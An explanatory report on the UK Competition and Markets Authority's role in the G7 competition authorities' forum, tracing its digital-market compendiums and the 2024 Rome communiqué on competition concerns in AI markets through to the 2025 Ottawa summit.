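# The UK Competition and Markets Authority and the G7 competition authorities' communiqué on AI

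## The G7 competition forum and the CMA's place in it

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law in the UK and reviews mergers. Competition law forbids firms from fixing prices with their rivals or abusing a dominant position, and lets authorities stop mergers that would weaken competition. The other members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, with the European Union as an extra member) have authorities that do much the same work. Since 2019 the G7 authorities have met to compare how they deal with digital markets. They discuss cases and new laws and publish joint documents. In Rome in October 2024, they and government policymakers agreed a communiqué, a joint statement with no legal force, on competition in artificial intelligence.

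The G7 competition authorities meet because they have concerns about the same services, but each can act only under its own law. A search engine or an app store works in much the same way in Ottawa, Tokyo and London, and the company that runs it is foreign to most of the authorities.

### The CMA and the Digital Markets Unit

The CMA oversees competition across the whole economy. Its *Digital Markets Strategy* (CMA, 2019) lists some of its digital cases, including a cartel of poster sellers who coordinated on Amazon Marketplace through a pricing algorithm, hotel booking sites whose rankings and discount claims could mislead customers, and the merger of the food-ordering platforms Just Eat and Hungryhouse. The CMA can also study a market where nobody has broken the law, and in 2019 it had just begun such a study of online platforms and digital advertising. It can undo a merger that has already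 been completed. On 30 November 2021, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021), it ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a search engine for short animated images.

Tools of this kind work one case at a time, and mostly after a firm has acted. In March 2019 an expert panel under the economist Jason Furman proposed supplementing them with a "digital markets unit" that would hold the most powerful firms to a code of conduct. Lawyers call this ex ante regulation, because the rules bind a firm in advance, without anyone first having to prove a breach of competition law. The government accepted the idea in principle and announced a new regime in November 2020. The CMA's *Digital Markets Taskforce* (2020) gave detailed advice on the design in December.

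Ministers launched the Digital Markets Unit (DMU) inside the CMA on 7 April 2021. The UK government's press release that day, *New watchdog to boost online competition launches*, described the unit as starting in "shadow" form, as Parliament had not yet given it any powers. The UK government's *Digital Markets Unit (non-statutory)* (2021) set out the unit's terms of reference. Its staff were to prepare for the planned regime, advise ministers on the regime's design, gather evidence and build contacts with industry and other regulators. Any investigation still had to rely on the CMA's existing powers.

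The CMA's digital markets unit launched in 2021, but it could not impose rules until the digital markets part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) came into force in January 2025. The CMA therefore attended four G7 summits, from London in 2021 to Rome in 2024, before the unit had these powers.

The regime's central concept is strategic market status (SMS), a label the CMA can give a firm that has substantial and entrenched market power, and a strategic position, in a particular digital activity. The label allows the CMA to set rules for how the firm must behave in that activity.

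### How the forum works

The forum has nine member authorities, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025). They are the CMA, Canada's Competition Bureau, France's Autorité de la concurrence, Germany's Bundeskartellamt, Italy's Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the US Department of Justice, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission's Directorate-General for Competition.

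The Commission's seat is important because it enforces EU competition law across the whole Union, including against the large platforms. France, Germany and Italy are therefore represented both by their own authorities and by the Commission. The UK has left the EU, so only the CMA represents it.

Ministries attend as well. The UK G7 Presidency (2021) reported that the authorities and the policymakers held separate discussions that year. The FTC called the 2022 event a "Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Summit", and Canada used the same name in 2025, when its Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development hosted the meeting alongside the Competition Bureau. The French economy ministry's competition and consumer directorate was co-host in Paris on 4 December 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs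 into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Including both groups makes sense because the authorities apply existing law, and the power to propose changes to it lies mostly with ministries.

The G7 presidency passes to another country every year, and the country that holds it hosts the competition meeting and picks the theme. Italy chose generative AI for 2024, and Canada chose algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices, for 2025. The Autorité de la concurrence (2026) wrote in its annual report that, at its initiative, the authorities would discuss the resources AI depends on, including data, computing power and energy. A subject can therefore lead the agenda one year and slip down it the next, regardless of what is happening in the market. A year can also pass without a meeting. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Tackling the global challenges of digital markets* that when the authorities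 met in London in 2021, they had last met in Paris in 2019.

Much of the analysis comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does economic research for its mostly wealthy members. It takes part in the summits and writes papers for them. Canada asked it for a note on algorithmic pricing. The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) reported that, for the Rome meeting, the OECD examined how advance rules and after-the-fact enforcement work together in digital markets.

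The forum's texts rest on consensus and are not binding, and a member that ignores one faces no penalty. The forum also does not decide cases. An investigation into Google or Meta stays with the authority that opened it, under that authority's own law. Attendance also seems to be optional. The published list of delegations at the October 2025 meeting in Ottawa does not include the United States, although both American agencies have entries in the G7 competition authorities' *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025), which was published alongside the meeting.

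The forum mostly lets members know what the others are doing. Andrea Coscelli, then the CMA's chief executive, explained why this is useful in an interview before the London summit, in Bloomberg Línea's *Brexit Britain's Antitrust Chief Counts on Global Help Taming Tech* (2021). Coscelli argued that no authority can pursue every problem, and expected the EU's case on Amazon's marketplace to benefit the UK although the CMA had no similar case at the time. The argument is good when a firm changes its conduct everywhere, but sellers in the UK gain nothing from a change limited to the EU.

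### Paris, 2019: the Common Understanding

Competition had not been on the G7's agenda before the French presidency of 2019. Isabelle de Silva, then head of the Autorité, said so in a speech to the G7 finance ministers at Chantilly on 17 July 2019, published as *Sommet des ministres des finances du G7* (2019). In 2018, France had suggested that the authorities discuss the digital economy. Their heads met in Paris, on the margins of OECD meetings, and in Colombia, at the annual conference of the International Competition Network, a worldwide association of competition authorities. Each authority sent contributions for a text meant to express "the most extensive consensus" among them.

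The competition authorities of the seven countries and the European Commission adopted the "Common Understanding" on competition and the digital economy in Paris on 5 June 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *G7 Announces Common Understanding of G7 Competition Authorities* (2019) describes the June meeting as preparation for the finance ministers, which fits de Silva's account of briefing the ministers' deputies in February and again in June.

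It has four parts. In the first, the authorities acknowledged that digital markets had benefited innovation, growth and consumers, and said that these benefits depended on the markets staying competitive. In the second, they wrote that recent cases showed competition law "generally provides competition authorities with the tools and flexibility" to deal with anticompetitive conduct in the digital economy. De Silva explained that this covered fast-moving markets, platforms that serve several groups of users at once, and free services. The authorities also wanted a better understanding, especially of algorithms, data and new business models. In the third part, they asked governments to check whether existing or proposed laws hindered competition, for instance by making entry more expensive and so protecting incumbents. In the fourth, they called for closer international cooperation, including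 on current cross-border cases.

The 2019 text discussed regulation largely as a possible obstacle to new firms. According to de Silva, none of its four parts called for special rules for large platforms.

How firmly the members held this view is another matter. De Silva told the ministers that the authorities might differ on particular issues, and that many countries were considering changes to their national law. The UK was one of them. The CMA had adopted the Common Understanding in June. In July it published its digital strategy, in which it undertook to use its existing powers to the full, to propose changes to them where necessary, and to support the government in considering new regulatory structures. Its chairman had already sent the business secretary a set of reform proposals in February. (On mergers the CMA was more relaxed, and thought the legal framework "largely fit for purpose".)

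Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because an authority can believe that its law is good enough to catch breaches and still want rules that apply without a breach. But they differ in emphasis, and a reader of the joint text alone would not have guessed where UK policy was heading.

International cooperation was the last of the seven priorities in the CMA's strategy. The CMA argued that the digital economy crosses borders more than almost anything else, so authorities had to work with each other and with governments. It promised "more and closer collaboration" and said it hoped to build on the Commission's cases against Google, the Bundeskartellamt's action against Facebook, and an Australian inquiry into digital platforms. The channels it named were direct contact with other authorities and four networks, including the OECD, the International Competition Network and the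 European Competition Network, through which the Commission and the EU's national authorities coordinate their work.

The G7 was not on that list. Two years later it had become more valuable to the CMA, probably partly because Brexit had taken the CMA out of the European network. The G7 was one of the remaining places where it could meet the Commission as a fellow member.

### London, 2021: the CMA as convener

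The G7's digital and technology ministers requested the second meeting when they met on 28 April 2021, chaired by Oliver Dowden, the UK's Digital Secretary. Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2021) undertook to invite the CMA to convene the competition authorities before the end of the year. The ministers said they would build on the Common Understanding, and recorded increasing international concern that firms with significant market power could abuse it to hold back digital markets. The authorities were to discuss long-term cooperation and better understand each other's enforcement, markets and policy plans. A separate meeting of officials would look at how regulation might promote competition. Both meetings were to draw on OECD work and report back to the G7.

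Formally, seven governments and the EU asked for the summit, though a British minister chaired the meeting that gave the job to a British authority.

The G7 Digital Competition Enforcers Summit took place in London on 29 and 30 November 2021. The UK invited Australia, India, South Africa and South Korea as guests, and Bdaily's *G7 digital market summit begins in London* (2021) reported that this was the first time the heads of the G7 authorities had met the heads of these four to discuss digital competition. Australia's Rod Sims took part remotely, according to the ACCC's *G7 enforcers summit of competition authorities discusses competition in digital markets*. The summit covered large platforms, app stores, online marketplaces, digital advertising, mobile ecosystems, cloud computing and algorithms, but AI was not a separate topic. The authorities also published their first compendium there,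 in which each reported its cases, laws and skills in digital markets.

The timing explains much of the UK's interest. Dowden had launched the DMU three weeks before chairing the ministers' meeting. On 20 July the government opened a consultation on the new regime, to which the CMA replied in *Government consultation on a new pro-competition regime for digital markets*. When the foreign authorities arrived in November, Parliament had still not legislated. The UK could learn from their experience and try to win them over. The government wanted the DMU to work with international partners so that the UK would remain "a global leader in shaping the debate". Under the DMU's terms of reference, contacts abroad would also lay the foundations for international regulatory coordination. The UK presumably had a defensive motive too, since global firms can argue more easily with a country that regulates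 them on its own than with one of several doing something similar.

The London summit seems to have recorded a change in the authorities' views more than it caused one, though it is hard to be sure. Freshfields contrasted the confidence of 2019 with the authorities' statement in London that there was growing agreement that they needed additional powers and safeguards. That is a real shift in two years, but the Commission had already proposed its Digital Markets Act, and Slaughter and May noted that reforms were in place or under way in nearly all the jurisdictions present.

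It did lead to further commitments. On 3 December the CMA and the two American agencies promised in a joint statement (CMA, 2021) that their heads and staff would stay in regular contact, "as priorities and resources allow". Policymakers published their own text on 15 December, the UK government's *G7 shared policy objectives for competition in digital markets* (2021). The law firm Wiggin wrote at the time that the compendium was supposed to be a one-off, but Germany updated it the following year, and the authorities have met under every presidency since.

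| Year | Host | Theme | Document issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | France | Competition and the digital economy | Common Understanding |
| 2021 | UK | Competition in digital markets | Compendium; policymakers' shared policy objectives |
| 2022 | Germany | Competition in digital markets | Updated compendium |
| 2023 | Japan | Digital competition | Communiqué; updated compendium |
| 2024 | Italy | Generative AI | Communiqué; discussion paper; OECD note |
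| 2025 | Canada | Algorithmic pricing | Updated compendium; OECD note |
| 2026 | France | Key inputs into AI | Hosts' press release |

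## The digital competition compendiums, 2021 to 2025

The forum's most regular product is the compendium, which opens with joint chapters, followed by the authorities' own entries. The authorities published editions in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025. They answered nearly the same questions each time, so a reader can follow how the group's shared views and the CMA's account of itself changed over four years.

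### How the authorities make one

The CMA edited the first edition, the G7 competition authorities' *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2021). Each authority wrote its own entry, answering four questions: how it had used enforcement and other tools in digital markets, what it had done to improve its own skills and organisation, which legal reforms had passed or were pending, and where its work had touched other policy areas, such as privacy or the survival of the news media. The joint chapters described what the entries had in common.

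After the first edition, the editor changed with the G7 presidency. The Bundeskartellamt edited the second *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (October 2022), and the Japan Fair Trade Commission edited the third, under the same title (November 2023). Both asked contributors to update their old entries, and long passages of the joint chapters carried over almost word for word. Italy's presidency in 2024 produced no edition. The 2025 edition came out under Canada's presidency and names no editor, but the Competition Bureau organised that year's summit and presumably edited it.

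The four topics in 2025 were enforcement and advocacy, internal capabilities, legislative reform, and collaboration with other agencies and policy areas. These are the 2021 questions in slightly different words. ("Advocacy" covers market studies, advice to governments and submissions to courts.)

The four countries that the UK invited as guests in 2021 took part in the first three editions but have no entries in the 2025 edition, reducing the number of contributors from thirteen to nine. The authorities gave no reason. The guests had supplied some of the more unusual material. In 2021, for instance, the joint chapters cited a Korean fine on platforms that had manipulated a search algorithm to favour their own products, and an Australian code on bargaining between platforms and news publishers.

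The joint chapters also shrank, from 34 pages in 2021 and nearly 50 in 2023 to about four in 2025.

### The joint chapters

In 2021 the G7 competition authorities argued that three features help explain why digital markets so often end up with one or a few large firms. The first is network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. The effect is direct when a user's friends join a social network, and indirect when an operating system's users attract app developers, whose apps attract more users. Second, many digital businesses are "multi-sided", meaning that they serve several groups and can charge one nothing while earning money from another, as a search engine does with its users and advertisers. Third, firms often need data to compete, and newcomers have little of it. Together, these features can cause a market to "tip" towards a few firms. The authorities acknowledged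 that network effects benefit users and can make platforms compete hard for scale. But a newcomer has to win many users before its service is worth having, so the leader's power tends to last.

This theory matters for the choice of legal tools because, if a firm's power comes from the way the market works, stopping one abuse leaves that power in place. The authorities came close to saying this when they wrote that many investigations had "not sufficiently restored competition", and that this suggested a need to reform existing laws and, in some cases, to add new regulation. They did not say which investigations they meant. Nearly all the authorities reported reforms that had passed or were under way, but Canada had none.

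The 2022 edition added another source of power, the "digital ecosystem". A large company may be active in many linked markets, combine data from all of them to develop new products, and make it harder for customers to leave any one of its services. In places the G7 competition authorities also replaced "market power" with the broader "positions of economic power". Both changes fit German law closely, since the Bundeskartellamt can designate a company for its importance "across markets". The 2023 edition, edited by Japan, added mobile operating systems and cloud computing as examples of ecosystems. The Japan Fair Trade Commission had been surveying both since 2021. The host could apparently shape the shared analysis a little, at least by adding to it.

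In 2025, the G7 competition authorities repeated almost none of this theory. They still worried about a few dominant platforms, and about firms that use their strength in one service to gain an advantage in another. They also mentioned control of data, the difficulty of switching services, pricing algorithms and restrictive contracts. But they no longer explained why digital markets tip or argued for new powers. They noted that "several" jurisdictions had introduced special rules, and that traditional enforcement "remains a cornerstone for most".

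The claims of unity also became weaker. In 2021 the authorities called the similarity of their concerns and approaches "unprecedented", and in 2023 the G7 competition authorities added that this view "has not wavered". The 2025 chapters do not repeat the claim, and they attribute one finding only to "some jurisdictions". Length may explain part of the change but not all of it, because a single paragraph would have been enough to keep the argument for reform.

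 Disagreement is the likelier cause: a text that needs every member's consent cannot recommend laws that one of them considers unnecessary.

AI, by contrast, gained space over time. In 2021 the joint chapters barely mentioned it, apart from a training course for US Department of Justice staff and a Korean government plan. The 2022 overview named algorithms among the new issues, but not AI. In 2023 the authorities added generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, and said that its need for data made access to data even more important. By 2025 they were concerned that the data held by large platforms, a critical resource for developing AI, could reinforce those platforms' position. They also listed work on generative AI by the French, Japanese and EU authorities. The list omits the CMA's review of foundation models (large AI models that can be adapted to many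 products), although the review came out in September 2023, before the French and Japanese reports.

The 2025 joint chapters do not mention the Rome communiqué either, a year after the authorities agreed it. Their short history of the project understandably skips from the 2023 edition to 2025, since it covers only the compendiums, but the passage on data and AI was an obvious place to mention the communiqué. The CMA's own entry also omits it.

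### The CMA's entries

The CMA's entries are a record of what it chose to show its peers, and the first and the latest differ a good deal.

In its 2021 entry, the CMA described the planned regime, for which the government had promised to legislate "when Parliamentary time allows". Firms with SMS would have to follow a code of conduct. The CMA could also make "pro-competition interventions", such as requiring a firm to share data or to let rival services work with its own. A special merger regime would allow "greater scrutiny" of these firms' acquisitions.

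In its 2025 entry, four years later, the CMA reported that the DMU oversaw a regime in force. The code had become conduct requirements, which the CMA sets for each designated firm, and the interventions remained. The merger part had been scaled back. The CMA wrote of "increased visibility" over mergers because SMS firms must report their most significant deals before completing them. This duty is useful, but it does not subject the deals to a tougher test, a difference the CMA did not point out.

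In January 2025 the CMA opened three investigations under the new digital markets law into whether firms had strategic market status (SMS). One covered Google's search business, and the other two covered the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The CMA consulted on proposed designations in June and July.

The entries also show the CMA building up its technical staff. In 2021 its Data, Technology and Analytics unit had around 35 people, including data scientists, engineers, digital forensics specialists and behavioural scientists. They had built a tool that searches past prices for signs that a manufacturer is dictating what shops charge, and ran a programme to work out how firms' algorithms behave in practice. By 2025 the CMA had brought this expertise together in a new directorate for data, technology and insight, which acts as its internal centre for AI and is developing AI tools to detect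 harm to competition and consumers. The directorate's analysis of technology trends fed into the SMS investigations. The 2025 entry gives no headcount, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was growth and how much was reorganisation.

The CMA's 2021 entry discusses algorithms but does not mention AI. The 2025 entry devotes passages to the foundation model review and to AI partnerships, which are investment and hiring arrangements between large technology firms and AI developers.

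The CMA's tone on mergers also changed. Its examples in 2021 were deals it had blocked or the companies had abandoned after it objected. In 2025 it listed many clearances, and stressed that it had sent only "a handful" of digital mergers to an in-depth investigation and prohibited even fewer. It also named investment, productivity and growth among what it watches in AI markets. Other authorities would have learned from this that the CMA wanted to look less interventionist, but the examples cannot show whether it had become so, because the CMA selected them itself.

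### New laws in the 2025 entries

The widest gap between members in the 2025 edition is over special laws for large platforms.

| Jurisdiction | Main legal change reported | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| UK | DMCC Act 2024 | The CMA designates a firm in a digital activity, then sets rules for that firm |
| EU | Digital Markets Act | The Commission designates "gatekeepers", which have six months to comply with a common list of duties |
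| Germany | Section 19a of the Competition Act (2021) | The Bundeskartellamt designates a firm, then can prohibit particular conduct |
| Japan | Mobile Software Competition Act (2024) | Designated providers of smartphone software must follow set prohibitions and duties |
| France | Law of May 2024 | The Autorité can investigate breaches of the EU act |
| Italy | Reforms of 2022 and 2023 | Firms that rely on key platforms count as economically dependent unless the platform proves otherwise; the authority can impose remedies after a market study |
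| Canada | Competition Act amendments, 2022 to 2024 | Stronger general rules on mergers and dominance, for all sectors |
| US | New merger guidelines and filing form | No special platform law |

In all four special regimes, an authority or government first designates a powerful firm, which then faces extra rules. The regimes set those rules differently. The EU wrote one list of rules for every gatekeeper, and had designated seven companies covering 23 services. The UK writes rules for each firm, which should fit each business better but takes work each time. Germany acts against specific practices by designated firms, and had designated Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Japan's law covers only smartphones and was due to take full effect on 18 December 2025.

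The US Department of Justice, by contrast, reported that Congress had considered several proposals and passed none, and that current antitrust law provides "sufficient enforcement tools". That view of the law is close to what all the members had agreed in their 2019 Common Understanding. The FTC did not make the same statement in its entry, but both agencies described work, following orders by President Trump, to identify and remove regulations they consider harmful to competition.

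In the 2021 compendium, the two American agencies reported on bills then before Congress, and the Department of Justice described four from the House Judiciary Committee in detail. These would have applied to platforms that had at least 50 million monthly users in the US (or 100,000 business users), had annual sales or a market value of at least $600 billion, and were critical trading partners. One bill would have banned such platforms from favouring their own products, and another could have forced them to sell businesses. The department said at the time that the bills' prospects for passage were uncertain.

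The US Department of Justice offered its cases against Google as proof that existing law works. The cases are serious but slow. The department sued over search in October 2020, won a ruling in August 2024 and obtained remedies in September 2025, almost five years after it began. Supporters of ex ante regulation would say that this delay is the problem, but nearly six years also passed between the Furman panel's proposal and the first day on which the CMA could use its new powers. The better argument for the UK regime is that once the CMA has designated a firm, it can add or change rules without proving a new breach, whereas a prosecutor who objects to a different practice may have to start again.

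On AI, the two camps are less distinct than they appear in the table. The French authority had strongly supported the EU's Digital Markets Act, but it said in its entry that the recommendations in its 2024 study of generative AI required no change to existing legislation.

### Uses and limits

A compendium is most useful where several authorities are looking at the same conduct, as with Google's advertising technology. According to the 2025 entries, the CMA had provisionally found in September 2024 that Google favoured its own ad exchange, and Canada's Competition Bureau had taken Google to a tribunal that November. An American court ruled against the company in April 2025, and the European Commission fined it €2.95 billion that September. An official working on one of these cases can see in a few pages who else has a case and how far it has got. Officials can also see which methods others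 use, such as the Commission's text analysis of company earnings calls to look for signs of collusion between tyre makers.

The authorities do not explain in their entries whether the remedies in these cases will fit together, or whether earlier ones worked. Each authority assesses itself. The CMA, for example, wrote that Google's commitments over planned changes to its Chrome browser had "protected competition and consumers", while it was proposing to release Google from them because Google had dropped the plan. The CMA may well be right, but it included no evidence from advertisers or rival firms in the entry. No one seems to check the entries closely either. The CMA dated the launch of its forum with other UK digital regulators to 2019 in the first edition and to 2020 in the latest.

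The compendiums contain no commitments to change anything. In 2021 the authorities wrote that compatible regimes would be "essential". The UK, the EU and Japan have since passed platform laws that use different tests for which firms they cover and different ways of setting the rules. No edition includes a plan for bringing these laws closer together.

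## The October 2024 communiqué on AI and what followed it in the G7

The G7 competition authorities' fullest joint statement on AI is the communiqué they agreed with government policymakers in Rome on 4 October 2024. In seven pages, they described what could go wrong in AI markets, listed six guiding principles and promised to enforce existing laws. Most of the ideas can be traced to texts from the year before.

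### From Tokyo to Rome

The authorities had already addressed generative AI at their Tokyo summit in November 2023. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Tokyo* (2023), the members named generative AI, blockchain (shared digital ledgers) and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) as fast-developing technologies in which they wanted to protect competition.

Asia News Network (2023) reported that the G7 members warned of large technology companies' hold on the data, specialist staff and cloud services that developers of generative AI need, and of conduct that could slow innovation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had large shares of the cloud market. The law firm Orrick, in *FTC, DOJ convene with G7 on AI policy future* (2023), reported that the members considered AI subject to existing competition law, and quoted their promise to "confront abuses if AI becomes dominated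 by a few players". The members also mentioned privacy, intellectual property and transparency.

In Tokyo the members wrote about acting once a few companies dominated AI, but in Rome they wanted to act before that happened.

The G7's industry, technology and digital ministers convened the Rome summit in a declaration from their March 2024 meeting, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Meet with G7 Enforcement Partners* (2024). Ministers had arranged the Tokyo meeting the same way, in a declaration of April 2023.

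Early in 2024 the authorities started a working group on AI, which studied generative AI and algorithms. Its discussion paper was the basis for the first day's talks in Rome, on enforcement and on spotting future problems. *G7 Competition*, a press release from the Italian authority, AGCM, says that AGCM set up the group and brought the paper to the summit. The Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024) credits the paper to all the participating authorities. Both can be true, since Italy held the presidency and would have organised the work.

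The second day's discussion, on policy and regulation, began with the OECD's note. The note covered large platforms in general and, according to the Bundeskartellamt, built on earlier publications for the G7. The working group's paper was therefore probably the more important source on AI.

The other source was a joint statement on competition in generative AI, which the CMA, the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the FTC published outside the G7 on 23 July 2024. According to *Fostering AI Innovation and Competition*, from the Italian research institute IAI, competition authorities had already been consulting companies and promoting research to find out where AI markets needed enforcement or new rules. The four agencies warned about control of key inputs, large companies extending their power into AI, and partnerships that could let those companies steer the market. They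 proposed three principles (fair dealing, interoperability and choice) and stressed that each agency would still make its own decisions.

All three warnings reappear in the Rome communiqué, as do interoperability and choice. So four of the nine G7 authorities had already agreed on much of its content ten weeks before the summit.

### The UK's part

The joint statement is also the clearest evidence of the CMA's influence on the communiqué, because there is little public record of its role in the G7 work. The AGCM held the summit in private for 35 delegates, on the afternoon of 3 October and the following morning. It listed the UK among the countries that sent antitrust and government delegations, but did not name the delegates. The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) named its president, Benoît Cœuré, as a delegate, and the Competition Bureau (2024) named Matthew Boswell, Canada's Commissioner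 of Competition.

The Italian, Canadian and German notices do not identify who represented the UK or describe what the CMA did in the working group. The Canadian notice lists the CMA as a G7 competition authority and describes the group as the authorities' joint project, so the CMA presumably took part, but it is unclear how much of the paper it drafted.

### The five competition concerns

The communiqué's first concern is control of inputs. A company that wants to build a foundation model needs specialised chips, a lot of computing power, data and people with rare skills. If only a few suppliers have these, they can charge high prices or choose whom to serve. The risk is greater when a supplier also competes with its customers, and the Bundeskartellamt noted that some suppliers are already active at several levels of the AI stack (the layers of supply from chips to applications). For example,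 a cloud company might rent computing power to an AI developer and also sell its own model. It loses rental income if it treats the developer badly, but gains model customers if the developer falls behind. When the gain is larger than the loss, it has a reason to offer its rival worse terms.

The next two concerns are self-preferencing and tying. Self-preferencing means treating one's own product better than a rival's on a service one controls, for instance when a company gives its own AI assistant the best place on a phone. Tying means supplying one product only together with another, such as office software that always comes with the same company's assistant. Most people keep what is already installed, so a rival with a better assistant can still lose users, revenue and the feedback that would have helped it improve. But many customers like a built-in assistant, and an authority has to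 show that a particular bundle shuts rivals out.

The members were also concerned about large companies extending the power they already have. A company that is strong in search or cloud computing can use its customers, data and money to win a new AI market. It can also use AI to protect its older business, for example by adding a chatbot to its search engine before an independent chatbot draws searches away. Self-preferencing and tying are ways of doing this, but a company that already reaches a billion people may only need to offer them a good AI product. That case is hard to address under competition law, which generally forbids abusing a strong position but not holding one.

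Partnerships are a concern because they can avoid merger review. An authority can usually review a deal only if one company gains control of another, or a certain degree of influence over it. A large company can avoid meeting that test by buying a minority stake, signing an exclusive cloud contract, or licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its founders and engineers. After a licensing and hiring deal, the start-up still legally exists but may no longer compete. According to the Bundeskartellamt's summary, the members said only that such projects "could weaken competition". That caution is reasonable because training a large model is very expensive, and some start-ups could not compete at all without a rich partner.

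Finally, algorithms can help companies collude, or keep prices high together instead of competing. Rivals may give their confidential data to the same pricing software, which then recommends prices to all of them. Or each company's own system may learn that rivals match every price cut within minutes, and stop cutting prices. Competition law can deal with shared software fairly well because the companies have at least chosen a common go-between, but it has more difficulty with systems that learn separately because the companies never agreed to anything.

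Unlike the other concerns, this one does not depend on who controls AI. Landlords or petrol stations could collude through algorithms even if hundreds of companies sold foundation models.

### Creators, consumers and privacy

The members also described three risks beyond competition, which the AGCM listed as human innovation and copyright, consumer protection, and privacy and data protection. The members wrote that together these risks could affect "the diversity of voices", the choices open to consumers and businesses, and the reliability of public information.

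Creators are at risk when AI companies train models on their work without paying and then sell products that compete with it. If creators earn less, they may produce less, and later models will have less new material to learn from. Market power makes this worse, because a publisher that depends on a search engine for its readers cannot easily refuse when the search engine's owner wants its articles. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright gave an example in its commentary on the summit. The French authority found that Google had used content from press agencies and publishers to train the model behind its Bard chatbot, later called Gemini, without telling them or giving them an effective way to opt out.

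Consumers can suffer if an AI product gives them false information or if a company misleads them about what the product can do. This is less closely linked to competition, since small companies can mislead people too, but customers who cannot judge quality are less likely to switch to a better product. Because data is useful for training, companies also have a reason to collect more of it, and people with few alternatives may have to accept less privacy.

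### What the members promised

The table lists the communiqué's six broad guiding principles, as the Competition Bureau summarises them, and the bodies that could do most to put each into practice.

| Principle | Aim | Who could do most |
|---|---|---|
| Fair competition | Open and fair AI markets | Competition authorities, through enforcement |
| Market entry and opportunity | Easier entry for new companies | Competition authorities, and governments that fund shared resources |
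| Consumer choice and interests | Clear and correct information | Consumer authorities (in the UK, the CMA is one) |
| Interoperability | AI systems that work with each other | Companies, or regulators with power to require it |
| Innovation | Conditions that support new ideas and business models | Companies and governments |
| Transparency and accountability | AI companies that answer for their actions | Legislators and several kinds of regulator |

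The Competition Bureau wrote that the authorities and policymakers had "made a commitment" to these principles, which overstates what they undertook. The Bundeskartellamt more accurately described them as principles to help societies benefit from AI. A competition authority cannot commit itself to making AI systems interoperable if its law gives it no way to require that.

The commitments in the communiqué concern the authorities' own work. The authorities agreed to stay vigilant and to enforce competition law in good time, within their existing powers. They also agreed to improve their understanding of AI technology and business models, keep monitoring the markets, and share what they learned with each other and with regulators in other fields. Their compendium entries show that most of them were already doing all this before they met in Rome.

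The members were much less definite about measures that would change the market. They wrote that it may help if developers release parts of their models openly, so that others can build on them without paying for the training again. Interoperability may help customers combine products or change supplier, and public computing capacity may give researchers and small companies an alternative to the large cloud providers. No member promised any of these measures. The members were similarly tentative about regulation, writing that AI-specific rules and other policies "may help ensure" that AI is safe, secure and trustworthy. In Tokyo, by contrast, they had stated in the opening paragraph of the G7's *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023) that it was increasingly important to "develop and implement" new or updated policies and frameworks, as well as to use existing tools.

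Phrases such as "where appropriate" weaken the text further. They let each country decide whether a measure suits its market and law, and other members cannot easily accuse it of breaking its word. Under such wording, the UK and the EU could use their special regimes for large platforms to impose interoperability on a powerful firm, while the United States could rely on court cases. This flexibility is probably why all the members could agree on the text, but it also means that the communiqué did little to bring their laws closer together.

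### Objections and replies

A sceptic could object that the authorities were acting on predictions, since the communiqué's concerns were mostly about what could happen. In October 2024 generative AI had been a mass product for less than two years, and new models appeared every few months. Authorities that intervene too early may block deals or products that would have helped consumers.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *International antitrust enforcers outline competition concerns in AI markets*, read the communiqué as a wish to deal with problems early. Norton Rose Fulbright likewise reported that the participating authorities thought timely intervention was key because AI was still at an early stage of development. This view follows from the theory in the early compendiums that digital markets can tip towards a few companies and are then hard to reopen to competition. The theory had held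 for search engines and social networks, but in 2024 it was unclear whether it held for AI models, since one person's use of a model does not obviously make it more valuable to the next.

Later evidence gives some support to both sides. In July 2026 the French authority published an opinion on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026), published by the French technology site Clubic, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the sector. So one new AI market became highly concentrated within two years of the Rome summit. But two of the three leaders are AI developers founded in the past eleven years or so, and the G7 authorities had worried most about established technology giants. Both have taken large investments from such giants, though, so the warning about partnerships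 looks better founded than a count of market leaders would suggest. Shares of a market this new could also change quickly.

Another objection is that the communiqué mixes competition with copyright and privacy. Competition authorities have no special expertise in copyright, and their goals can conflict with those of other regulators. For example, a strict privacy rule may do more harm to small advertising companies that buy data than to a platform that collects its own. Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, defended the wider scope on the day of the summit. He argued that competition problems "can increase exponentially" where they meet intellectual property, consumer protection and data protection, and that authorities therefore share experience across disciplines as well as across borders.

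"Exponentially" is an exaggeration, but the basic argument is sound, and the French decision on Google's use of news content illustrates it well. Regulators also have a reason to talk to each other when two goals conflict, but the communiqué gives no guidance on which goal should take priority.

The last objection, that the text binds nobody, is true. Roberto Rustichelli, the AGCM's president, saw in the summit "the potential we unlock when Authorities join forces for common goals". A more practical defence is that a shared list of concerns makes it easier for authorities to compare cases, and that companies planning an AI partnership know all nine authorities will ask similar questions about it. This is plausible but hard to test, because an authority that opened an AI case in 2025 might well have done so without the communiqué.

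### Ottawa and Paris

The next two summits each took one of the communiqué's concerns further. Canada chose algorithmic pricing for the meeting that ended in Ottawa on 2 October 2025. This topic extends beyond AI, since much pricing software follows simple rules written by a person, but it leaves out chips, models and partnerships. In the press release published by the Autorité de la concurrence, Boswell described a "deep exchange" on enforcement and the policies needed to address "a growing practice that crosses borders". The meeting produced no successor to the Rome communiqué.

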